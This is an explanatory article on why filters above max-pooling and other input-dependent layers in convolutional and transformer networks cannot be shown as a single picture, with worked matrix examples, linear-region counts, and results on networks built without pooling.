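# Why the learned filters of deep networks are hard to visualise when pooling makes the mapping depend on the input

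## Filters, feature maps and pooling in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image, represented as a grid of numbers, into an output such as a label ("teapot", "beagle"). It does this layer by layer, mostly by multiplying and adding with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at random values, then adjusts them over many labelled examples to reduce the network's errors. In the convolutional layers, the weights form small arrays called filters, and each filter slides over its layer's entire input.

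The weights of a first-layer filter usually form a small picture of what the filter responds to. Deeper filters usually can't be pictured directly from their weights, partly because of what they take as input and partly because of max-pooling, an operation often placed between layers. Knowing exactly what each step of the network computes helps to separate these two causes.

### Convolution and channels

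A grey-scale image is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network applies a filter by placing it over the top-left corner of the grid, multiplying each of the filter's weights by the pixel beneath it and adding up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats this, row after row, until the filter has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map.

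The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives a small example. The image has the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and the filter has the rows 0 1 and 2 3. With the filter at the top-left corner, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, so the feature map is a 2 by 2 grid. A real layer also adds a constant, the bias, to every sum.

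A more useful filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1, and subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On a white image (all ones) with a black band (zeros) down the middle, the feature map is 1 where white changes to black from left to right, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 elsewhere. If the image is turned on its side, the feature map is zero throughout, because this filter responds only to vertical edges. In the textbook, a program then learns the filter from the image and the desired feature map. It starts with two random weights, which after ten rounds of correction are about 1.04 and −0.93.

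The word "unit" can mean a filter's response at one position or its response over the whole feature map, so it helps to specify which. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so an edge filter responds the same way to the same edge in the top corner of the image and in the middle.

A colour image has three channels, which are separate grids of red, green and blue values. A filter has a slice of weights for each channel. Each slice produces a sum, and the filter's response is the total of these sums. In a two-channel example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, one slice gives 19, the other gives 37, and the response is 56. One filter produces one feature map however many channels go in, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. These maps are the input channels of the next layer, which causes much of the difficulty with deep filters.

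### ReLU, pooling and the receptive field

After a convolution, most networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every number in the feature map. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. In the edge example, the −1s become 0, so the feature map now marks only the places where white changes to black.

Without the ReLU or a similar nonlinear step between them, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution, so there would be little point in stacking them. Suppose the (1, −1) filter runs over three pixels *a*, *b*, *c*, and a second (1, −1) filter runs over the results. The outcome is (*a* − *b*) − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − 2*b* + *c*, which a single filter with the weights 1, −2, 1 computes in one step.

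Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarising small blocks of it. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each block, and average pooling keeps the mean. Here is a 4 by 4 feature map, followed by what 2 by 2 max-pooling and 2 by 2 average pooling make of it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 6 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{max: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{average: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

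The top-left block holds 1, 0, 3 and 0, so its maximum is 3 and its mean is 1. If the 1 rose to 2, the max-pooled output would not change, while the average would rise to 1.25. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, and the position of that value depends on the image. Neither kind of pooling has weights to learn, and both treat each channel separately.

Pooling was introduced to make networks tolerate small shifts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* illustrates this with a 4 by 4 feature map that is zero except for a single 1. Moving the 1 from the first column to the second leaves the max-pooled output unchanged, because both columns fall in the same pooling block. Moving it to the third column puts it in the next block, so the 1 in the output moves to the neighbouring cell. The tolerance therefore holds only for shifts within a block. Average pooling behaves the same way,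 except that the output value is 0.25 instead of 1.

Many newer networks shrink their feature maps with a strided convolution instead of pooling. The filter moves two pixels at a time rather than one, which halves the width and height of the feature map, and training sets how much each value in a neighbourhood contributes. These networks often keep one pooling step near the end, which averages each feature map to a single number.

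Each layer also widens a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect that unit. After one 2 by 2 convolution, a unit's receptive field is four pixels. After a second, it is a 3 by 3 patch of nine pixels. Pooling and strides make receptive fields grow much faster, because neighbouring values in a shrunken map correspond to places further apart in the image.

### Why a first-layer filter makes a picture

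The best-known pictures of filters come from AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and 11 high, with one slice each for red, green and blue.

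One can draw such a filter by treating its weights as pixel values, after rescaling them to the range a screen can show, since some are negative. The red, green and blue slices supply the red, green and blue components of each pixel, so the 363 weights become a coloured tile of 121 pixels. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, write that this works for AlexNet because an 11 by 11 tile is big enough to show a pattern and the three channels are colours.

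The tiles are easy to read. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Looking at parameters*, describe several from a later version of AlexNet. One shows a round green spot on red, another a diagonal red strip on blue, and others show stripes. The slides also include the 32 first-layer filters of a smaller network trained on handwritten digits. These are grey because the input has only one channel, and they look like short edges at various angles.

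A picture of the weights would be a mere curiosity if it had no bearing on what the filter responds to. In the first layer it does, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Write the filter's weights as one long list *w* and the pixels beneath it as a list *x* of the same length. The response is then

$$w \cdot x + b = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta + b,$$

where *b* is the bias, the double bars mean the length of a list regarded as an arrow, and *θ* is the angle between the two arrows. Raising the contrast of a patch makes *x* longer and can push the response up without limit, so a fair comparison has to hold the length of *x* fixed. Once it is fixed, only the angle matters. The response is greatest when the angle is zero, which is to say when the patch is proportional to the filter. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, start from this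 fact in their search for something similar in deeper layers.

Among three patches of the same length, the two-weight edge filter (1, −1) responds most strongly to the one that matches its weights. The patch (1, −1) gives a response of 2, (1.41, 0) gives about 1.41 and (1, 1) gives 0. Pixels can be negative because networks usually receive images with the average brightness subtracted, so −1 means darker than average. The ReLU that follows does not change which patch gives the strongest response, since it never puts a weaker response above a stronger one.

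The tile shows the patch that the filter responds to most. The filter also responds to other patches. For example, a filter whose tile is a green spot on red will respond somewhat to a green spot on brown. The tile, its scale and the bias are together enough to calculate the filter's response to any patch.

### A second-layer filter as raw numbers

A later note, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014), describes a slightly different AlexNet with 64 filters in the first layer and 192 in the second. Many people now meet this version first because the software library PyTorch distributes it already trained. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, an image passes through the 64 first-layer filters, then a ReLU, and then max-pooling over slightly overlapping 3 by 3 windows before it reaches the second layer.

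Each of the 192 second-layer filters has 64 slices of 5 by 5 weights, one slice for each first-layer filter. That makes 1,600 weights per filter and a little over 300,000 for the layer. Fleuret draws 15 of the 64 slices for 20 of the 192 filters, as rows of small grey squares with one square per slice. These 300 squares look like noise with the odd bright or dark patch, and Fleuret concedes that it is difficult to tell from them what the filters do.

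The weights of a later layer are hard to display mainly because, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues put it, the meaning of the channels is lost. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives a different reason, which is that the filter has far more than three channels and a screen has only three colours. This is a lesser problem, because the difficulty would remain even if the first layer had only three filters. A second-layer filter would then have exactly three slices, and a program could show them in red, green and blue. The result would still not depict anything in the image, because red would now mean "the first filter responded here".

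Suppose that one slice of a second-layer filter belongs to the first-layer filter for a diagonal red strip on blue, and that this slice has a single large weight in its upper left corner. The second-layer filter then responds more strongly when there is a diagonal red strip towards the upper left of its window. But the slice itself is a grey square with one bright corner, which shows neither the red nor the diagonal. To interpret the whole second-layer filter, the reader has to know what each of the 64 first-layer filters detects and imagine the combined effect of all the slices. Dive into Deep Learning also cautions that training adjusts the channels to be useful together, so an edge may correspond to a mixture of several channels rather than to any one of them.

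As in the previous section, a deep filter's response is a sum of weights times inputs, plus a bias. But the inputs are now 64 pooled feature maps rather than pixels, and a pattern across 64 feature maps is no easier to look at than the filter itself. The pattern that matches the filter's weights may not even be a possible input. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no image can produce feature maps that match the negative weights.

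A second-layer filter's grid of weights is also much smaller than the image patch it responds to. First-layer units in this network sit 4 pixels apart, so a 3 by 3 pooling window over 11-pixel filters covers 11 + 2×4 = 19 pixels from side to side. Pooled values sit 8 pixels apart, and a second-layer filter spans five of them, so its 5 by 5 grid of weights covers a patch measuring 19 + 4×8 = 51 pixels on each side. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the influence of pixels within a receptive field follows a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the field has real influence.

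Even without max-pooling, a second-layer filter consists of 64 slices of weights on the outputs of other filters, not on colours. If the ReLU were removed as well, one could merge the two layers by arithmetic, as with the weights 1, −2, 1 above, and draw the result. Visualising the filter therefore requires converting it back into pixels. Max-pooling adds a separate difficulty because it makes that conversion change from one image to the next.

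Erhan and colleagues wanted a quick way to show, as an image, what a unit in any layer of a network computes, and they wanted it to work for many kinds of network. Researchers have since tried several ways to find out what one deep filter in a trained network responds to.

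## Why a deep filter has no single picture when max-pooling lies below it

When only convolutions lie below a second-layer filter, one matrix multiplication converts it into pixel weights. If the image's pixels are listed in a column *x*, sliding the first filter over the image is the same as multiplying *x* by a matrix *F*₁. Each row of *F*₁ holds the filter's weights, shifted one step from the row above. The second filter has its own matrix *F*₂, so the two layers together compute *F*₂*F*₁*x*. The product *F*₂*F*₁ contains the pixel weights. It does not depend on the image, and its rows all hold the same pattern in different places, so one picture is enough to show the filter.

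Max-pooling comes between the two matrices. For any one image, it too amounts to multiplying by a matrix, which has one row per block, with a 1 in the column of the block's largest value and zeros elsewhere. The image's switches, *s*, are the record of which position held the largest value in each block, and they fix this selection matrix, *P*(*s*). The two layers then compute

$$F_2\,P(s)\,F_1\,x, \qquad \text{where } s \text{ depends on } x.$$

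The effective filter of a unit at one position is the matching row of *F*₂*P*(*s*)*F*₁. Its entries are weights on pixels, so we can draw it. But another image may have different switches *s*, and the same *F*₁ and *F*₂ then give a different effective filter.

### A network with five pixels

A strip of five pixels, *x*₁ to *x*₅, is enough to show this. The first filter is the edge filter [1, −1], which gives four differences: *z*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *z*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₃, *z*₃ = *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *z*₄ = *x*₄ − *x*₅. Max-pooling keeps the larger of *z*₁ and *z*₂ and the larger of *z*₃ and *z*₄. The second filter, [1, 1], adds the two survivors. There are no biases or ReLUs yet. The response is

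$$y = \max(x_1 - x_2,\; x_2 - x_3) + \max(x_3 - x_4,\; x_4 - x_5),$$

or, in words, the largest one-step fall in brightness among the first three pixels plus the largest among the last three.

Input A is [5, 1, 4, 0, 0]. Its differences are 4, −3, 4 and 0, so pooling keeps *z*₁ and *z*₃, and the response is 4 + 4 = 8. Multiplying the matrices gives the effective filter:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

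Applied to A directly, this filter gives 5 − 1 + 4 − 0 = 8, as it should.

Input B is [5, 5, 3, 0, 0], with differences 0, 2, 3 and 0. Pooling now keeps *z*₂ and *z*₃, the response is 5, and the effective filter is [0, 1, 0, −1, 0]. Two more combinations are possible, which makes four effective filters in all:

| Values kept | Effective filter | Applied to A | Applied to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ and *z*₃ | [1, −1, 1, −1, 0] | 8 | 3 |
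| *z*₁ and *z*₄ | [1, −1, 0, 1, −1] | 4 | 0 |
| *z*₂ and *z*₃ | [0, 1, 0, −1, 0] | 1 | 5 |
| *z*₂ and *z*₄ | [0, 1, −1, 1, −1] | −3 | 2 |

B's filter gives the network's exact response to B. Applied to A, it gives 1, but the network's response to A is 8. Anyone who took a drawing of B's filter as a picture of the unit would expect A to barely activate the unit.

(The network's response is the largest number in each column because both weights in the second filter are positive. With a negative weight, a larger pooled value would lower the response, and the shortcut would fail.)

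Each effective filter in the table is the sum of two copies of [1, −1]. One copy starts at pixel 1 or 2 and the other at pixel 3 or 4, depending on the switches. In B's filter, the copies start at pixels 2 and 3, so they overlap and cancel at pixel 3. Effective filters in a real network are also sums of copies of first-layer filters, each scaled by a second-layer weight, and each switch moves one copy within its pooling block. In the 64-filter AlexNet, a switch can move its 11-pixel-wide copy up to 8 pixels across and 8 down.

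The five-pixel unit has three best inputs of any given length, while a first-layer filter has only one. Three of the unit's four effective filters have length 2, and B's has length √2. Scaling any of the three longer ones down to length 1 gives an input with a response of 2, the highest possible for an input of that length.

Average pooling would remove the problem. Its matrix has a ½ for each value in a block whatever the image, so the product is always [0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5]. This is the mean of the four filters in the table, but it equals none of them and summarises them poorly. It gives 2.5 for both A and B, and it has zero weight on the second and fourth pixels, where all four filters have a 1 or a −1.

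An experiment with trained networks suggests that the average is no substitute there either. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on small photographs in ten classes, using pooling that passes on one value from each block at random, favouring larger values. Switching to max-pooling after training gave an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 53.5% for average pooling. Part of that difference probably comes from scale rather than blending, since averages are smaller than the values the later layers were trained on.

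### ReLU gates and the piecewise-affine account

Biases and ReLUs fit into the same algebra. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so its gate is open or closed. A diagonal matrix *D*(*g*), with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one, has the same effect. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ as the biases of the two layers, the output before any final ReLU is

$$F_2 P(s) D(g)\,(F_1 x + b_1) + b_2 \;=\; A[x]\,x + b[x],$$

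where *A*[*x*] = *F*₂*P*(*s*)*D*(*g*)*F*₁ collects everything that multiplies the pixels and *b*[*x*] collects the rest. The square brackets are a reminder that *A* and *b* depend on the image, though only through its switches and gates. Deeper networks just have more matrices in the product.

This formula comes from *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018), which proves that it holds for a large class of networks, including convolutional ones. The paper treats a ReLU and a max-pool as the same kind of operation because both output the largest of several candidates. The candidates are the incoming value and zero for a ReLU, and four values for a 2 by 2 max-pool. Each candidate is an affine function of the layer's input (a weighted sum plus a constant), so the result is an affine spline, a function made of affine pieces joined without gaps. The paper calls the rows of *A*[*x*] "signal-dependent"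 templates. The network multiplies each template with the image entry by entry and adds up the results, as it does with a first-layer filter, but these templates change with the image.

If the five-pixel network has a ReLU after its first filter, inputs A and B keep their effective filters, because the differences that pooling kept were positive. But the input [0, 1, 3, 4, 0] has differences −1, −2, −1 and 4. The ReLU sets the first three to zero, leaving only *z*₄, so the effective filter is [0, 0, 0, 1, −1], which is not in the table. Each pooling block now has three states (left, right and off), so the unit has nine effective filters instead of four. A ReLU can therefore make a filter depend on the input even in a network without pooling.

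One can always work out the effective filter for a particular image. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) do this by following the input through the network, noting which linear piece each operation uses, and multiplying those pieces together. They proposed drawing the resulting weights to study a hidden unit, with a separate drawing for each linear piece of the unit's function.

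All images with the same switches and gates share one effective filter and form a region of the space of possible images, usually called a linear region. The five-pixel network without the ReLU has four such regions, with borders where two values in a block tie, at *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ = 0 and *x*₃ − 2*x*₄ + *x*₅ = 0. The filter changes at a border, but the response does not jump, because the filters on either side give the same response there.

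### How many effective filters one unit can have

When a 3 by 3 filter sits above 64 channels, with non-overlapping 2 by 2 pooling in between, each unit of the filter takes in 3×3×64 = 576 pooled values. Each value comes from one of four positions, so there are at most 4⁵⁷⁶ switch settings, or about 10³⁴⁷. If "off" counts as a fifth state for each block, the limit rises to 5⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁴⁰³.

The true number is smaller because the switches are not independent. For example, if one first-layer filter is the negative of another, one has its largest response in a block where the other has its smallest, so their switches for that block can never select the same position. More generally, all 576 blocks are computed from the same few pixels. If the first-layer filters are 3 by 3, the unit's receptive field is 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 numbers in colour.

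Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved a bound that takes this into account. When there are more pools than input numbers, some combinations of settings can't occur, and the simple product gives way to a sum that stops at the number of inputs:

$$1 + \sum_{k=1}^{192} \binom{576}{k}\, 3^k \;\approx\; 10^{249}.$$

This lowers the count by nearly a hundred powers of ten but still leaves far more settings than anyone could draw. The bound is much lower along a straight line through the space of images, such as a gradual fade from one photograph to another. Each block can change its switch at most three times along the way, so the fade passes through at most 1 + 3×576 = 1,729 settings.

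Overlapping windows like AlexNet's rule out more combinations, because if two windows both have their maximum among the positions they share, it must be at the same position. For pooling along a single row of values, *Enumeration of max-pooling responses with generalized permutohedra* (2022) gives exact formulas for the number of possible combinations, based on window size and stride. Two windows of three values each, laid over four values, have seven possible combinations rather than nine. A combination that is possible for a grid of arbitrary numbers may never occur in a photograph.

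Evidence about trained networks comes mostly from small ones, because counting the regions of a large network exactly is usually infeasible. For a ReLU network with *N* units, Montúfar and colleagues give an upper bound of 2^*N* regions, one for each pattern of open and closed gates. They also show that, with well-chosen weights, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found far fewer regions in practice.

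In one experiment, a network with three layers of 32 units learned to classify handwritten digits. Lines through the all-zero image and a digit crossed about as many regions as the network had units, 96. Scrambling some of the labels to force the network to memorise raised the number only slightly. In another experiment, a network of the same size had to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start of training, and the count never grew beyond a small multiple of that.

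These results are less reassuring for images than the paper's title suggests. The low region counts are for lines and planes. For the full space of inputs, the theorem gives a bound well below 2^*N* only when a network has many more units than inputs, but the digit network had 96 units for 784 pixels. The networks were also fully connected, without filters or pooling. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional networks but had not checked the details. Goujon and colleagues later extended the result for lines to random networks built from any piecewise-linear parts. They found that the expected number of regions along a line grows at most in proportion to depth, width and the number of pieces in each nonlinear step.

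The 96 regions along a line have different switches or gates, and usually different effective filters. Two images can therefore have different filters even if only one border separates them.

For visualisation, how much the filters differ matters more than how many there are. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) examines this in trained ReLU networks. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that many of these networks' regions are redundant because they have similar affine functions. Counting regions can therefore greatly overstate the number of visibly different pictures.

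Training also affects the regions. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), two common techniques, batch normalisation and dropout, produce more of them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that in several kinds of network, the borders between regions move away from the training examples late in training. Each example then sits inside a larger region, so a picture of its effective filter also holds for more of the images close to it, though not necessarily for a different photograph.

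### Early statements, and what follows from them

Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) had already set out the core of the argument in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. Their network built an image from feature maps, the reverse of what an ordinary network does, but it used max-pooling and stored the switches for each image. They noted that pooling is linear once the switches are fixed, and wrote it as a binary selection matrix like *P*(*s*) above. They also observed that images share filters but not switches, so the feature maps of two images are not directly comparable because they "use different bases". A basis here is the set of pixel patterns that the numbers in a feature map stand for. To illustrate this, they took one activation from the same fourth-layer feature map for each of several images, including faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner,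 and projected it back to the pixels. The results looked quite different.

Zeiler and colleagues deliberately included the switches so that one filter could adapt to many shapes. Without them, the network would need an enormous number of filters, one for every possible shape of a corner or T-junction. This adaptability also means that no single picture can represent the filter.

A year later, Zeiler and Fergus (2012), in *Differentiable Pooling for Hierarchical Feature Learning*, called second-layer filters "difficult to understand directly". Instead of one picture for each of their 48 second-layer filters, they drew 16. Each was a projection of a different activation, made with the pooling settings of the image it came from. (Their pooling was a smooth relative of max-pooling, but its settings also varied from image to image.)

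In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that a projection made with switches is conditioned on an image and "does *not* directly visualize learned features". They added that no single image most strongly activates a unit in the higher layers, which they attributed to those layers' greater tolerance of variation. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, since their own network didn't use it.

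No information is missing from the weights. In the five-pixel network, the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1 and the rule "keep the larger" determine the response to every possible input. The switches are not extra parameters, because they follow from the weights and the image. Balestriero and Baraniuk similarly point out that the weights and biases implicitly fix the borders of the regions.

The weights of a first-layer filter can be drawn as one picture, but this doesn't work for a filter above max-pooling, because no single array of pixel weights gives the right response to every input. Several quite different inputs may also tie for the strongest response. The unit may still be easy to describe in some other way. The five-pixel unit, for example, has four effective filters, but it simply adds the largest fall in brightness on the left to the largest fall on the right.

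Changing the switches visibly alters the picture, which counts against using one approximate picture for every input. Zeiler and colleagues showed this by altering the switches and rebuilding images from a layer's 25 strongest activations. Spreading each value evenly over its block blurred the result, and placing it at the block's centre made edges jitter. Both changes also made it harder for a classifier to recognise the objects. Their method pooled across neighbouring feature maps as well as neighbouring positions, and discarding the record of which map each value came from severely deformed the objects.

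In their 2013 stochastic-pooling experiments, Zeiler and Fergus ran a similar test on a photograph of a horse. When they drew the switches at random but favoured positions with larger values, the projections from the third layer showed only small local deformations. When every position was equally likely, almost all of the horse's structure disappeared, especially if the change was in the lower layers. Small shifts seem to be harmless as long as the pieces of the picture still line up with one another, and the image's own activations keep them lined up. Both tests used many activations at once, so they are only indirect evidence about a single filter. They suggest that one picture could serve for images with nearly the same switches, and that a picture made without a particular image would lose much of the detail.

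## Whether removing pooling removes the difficulty

If max-pooling were the only cause of the difficulty, the deep filters of a network without it would be easy to visualise. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues built such a network and tried to visualise its filters. They mainly wanted to know whether image networks need pooling at all, so they first checked whether removing it did any harm.

### A network without pooling

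"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" gives three possible reasons why pooling helps. Pooling may make the network more tolerant of small changes, it shrinks the feature maps so that later filters cover more of the image, and it keeps the channels separate, which may make training easier. The paper suggests that only the shrinking matters, and a convolution with a stride of two does that just as well.

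The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and three networks with max-pooling, A, B and C. Each had three variants. One dropped the pooling layers and raised the stride of the convolution before each of them. Another replaced each pooling layer with a new convolution of stride two. Since the new convolutions add weights, an improvement could simply have come from the larger size, so a third variant kept the pooling and added an extra convolution before each pool. The test errors were:

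| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With max-pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Pooling dropped, stride raised | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Extra convolution before each pool | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |
| Pooling replaced by convolution | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |

The bottom two rows are the fair comparison, because those versions have about the same number of weights. The version with pooling does slightly better in network A and slightly worse in B and C. Differences this small don't mean much, especially as the training schedule came from trials with network A and only the learning rate varied between versions.

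On ImageNet, a larger all-convolutional network got 41.2% of its first guesses wrong, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, which has six times as many weights. This was a single run with no matching pooled network for comparison, and it was presented as a proof of concept. Still, a network without max-pooling can evidently recognise photographs about as well as AlexNet did.

### Only the lowest layers could be drawn

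A network without pooling has no switches, so Springenberg and colleagues could send an activation backwards to the pixels without choosing an image first. This gave one clear pattern per filter in the first three layers of the ImageNet network, but no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers.

Visualising three layers is less of an advance than it sounds, because these three are in effect equivalent to AlexNet's first layer and the pooling above it. The first layer has 11 by 11 filters that move 4 pixels at a time, the second has 1 by 1 filters, and the third has 3 by 3 filters. A third-layer unit therefore covers 11 + 2×4 = 19 pixels across, exactly as much as one pooled value in AlexNet. The striped edge filters found in AlexNet's first layer appear here only in the third. The published patterns stop just before the fourth layer, which has 5 by 5 filters and covers 51 pixels, like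 AlexNet's second layer.

The paper's explanation, mentioned earlier, was that filters in higher layers tolerate too much variation for any single image to represent them. This tolerance, called learned invariance, comes from training rather than from pooling. If a unit responds equally to a dog's face from the front and from the side, no single picture can represent it, with or without pooling.

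A network can learn this kind of tolerance without pooling because ReLUs can do the same job. For any two numbers that are not negative,

$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

Two convolutions with a ReLU between them can compute max(*a*, *b*) as *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*). If the five-pixel network has a ReLU after its first filter, replacing its pools with this formula leaves every response unchanged. The ReLU's gate is open when *a* is larger and closed when *b* is larger, so it carries the same information as the pooling switch did. Nobody has shown that the all-convolutional network learned to do this, but its design allows it.

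The results may also have been blank because the backward pass used no image, and so ignored which gates an image would open. Guided backpropagation, which also uses the gates opened by a particular image, produced sharp pictures from the higher layers, so some of the missing detail was evidently in the gates. This fits with learned invariance. A unit with fixed pixel weights has only one best input of a given length, so a unit with several different best inputs must have weights that change with the input.

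In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) warped photographs by shifting a grid of points by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and measured how much each layer's response changed relative to the usual difference between its responses to two unrelated photographs. Before training, networks with max-pooling tolerated the warping better than networks with strided convolutions. After training on ImageNet, the two kinds were almost equally tolerant at every layer, and the pooled networks had become less tolerant than when they started. On CIFAR-10, networks using five different ways of shrinking the feature maps also ended up with similar tolerance.

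Much of the tolerance came from smoother filters, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. A smooth filter behaves like a blur followed by an ordinary filter, and its weights are the same for every image. A filter that tolerates small warps could therefore have a blurrier picture without having more pictures. The invariance that made filters hard for Springenberg and colleagues to visualise is probably broader, covering different views or different-looking examples.

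### Which components depend on the input

As in the previous section, we can write what any component does to one image as a matrix, plus a constant if necessary. If another image needs a different matrix, the component makes the mapping depend on the input.

| Component | What it does | Same matrix for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Takes a weighted sum over a window | Yes |
| Average pooling | Takes the mean of each block | Yes |
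| Stride | Skips positions | Yes |
| Batch normalisation after training | Rescales using stored averages | Yes |
| Max-pooling | Keeps the largest value in each block | No |
| ReLU | Passes a value on or outputs zero | No |
| GELU, SwiGLU | Multiply a value by a factor that varies smoothly with the input | No |
| Attention | Averages over positions with weights computed from the input | No |
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | Rescale using the input's own statistics | No |

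Attention is the main operation of the transformer, the design behind most current language models and many vision models. A transformer cuts an image into patches, or a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and keeps a list of numbers for each. An attention layer transforms these lists and gives each patch a weighted average of the results from other patches. It computes the weights by comparing the patches with one another, so the weights differ from image to image.

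If all the attention weights are equal, attention is average pooling. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, attention selects a single patch, much as max-pooling selects a single value. But a switch in AlexNet can move its copy of a first-layer filter by at most 8 pixels, while attention can draw on a patch from the far side of the image.

Normalisation causes a milder form of the difficulty. RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). For a single patch, this scales the effective filter without changing its shape. The shape changes only when a later step combines patches that were divided by different amounts.

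Max-pooling is now uncommon in large models, but the other input-dependent components remain common. The vision encoders in Google's Gemma 4 are transformers that work on 16-pixel patches (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) family includes vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of vision transformer. The original uses layer normalisation and GELU, the largest DINOv3 model uses SwiGLU, and Apple's AIMv2 uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

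When current vision models shrink their feature maps, they often use an operation that is the same for every input. Gemma 3 uses average pooling to reduce a 64 by 64 grid of patches to 16 by 16, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The object detector in *YOLO26* (2026) mostly uses convolutions with a stride of two, though it keeps one block that pools at several sizes.

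Language models have rarely used max-pooling, yet many of their steps depend on the input. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds that their structure has stayed much the same since 2019, with SwiGLU replacing GELU. Many now mix two kinds of layer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, give the examples of OLMo3, which has one full attention layer for every three that attend only to nearby tokens, and Qwen3.5, which has one for every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

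The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with RMSNorm, attention with additional gates, and SwiGLU. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks. The router works rather like a switch, with about 4×10¹⁴ possible selections per token in each of these layers.

For any one input, even a model like this can be written as a matrix. Golden (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and others by holding the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values for one text. The resulting matrices reproduced the model's output to a relative error of about one in a million.

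Golden's matrices are different for every text, and each is accurate only for the exact input that produced it. This makes them less convenient than the effective filters of a ReLU network, which stay the same throughout a linear region. The matrices are also not unique, because SwiGLU multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden froze one of them. Freezing the other instead would give a different matrix with the same output.

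### Making each effective filter readable

Removing every input-dependent component would solve the problem, but the network would then be no more powerful than a single layer. Some researchers have instead kept the dependence and tried to make it readable.

Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic operation of the network. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written *ŵ*, and makes the angle *θ* between weights and input count for more than it does in an ordinary filter:

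$$\hat{w} \cdot x \;\times\; |\cos\theta|^{\,B-1}.$$

With *B* = 1, the B-cos transform is an ordinary weighted sum. With *B* = 2, an input at 45 degrees to the weights gets 50% of the maximum response, compared with 71% when *B* = 1. The response can never exceed the length of the input, and equals it only when the weights and the input point the same way. Training raises the output for the correct class, which pushes the weights in every layer towards patterns typical of that class.

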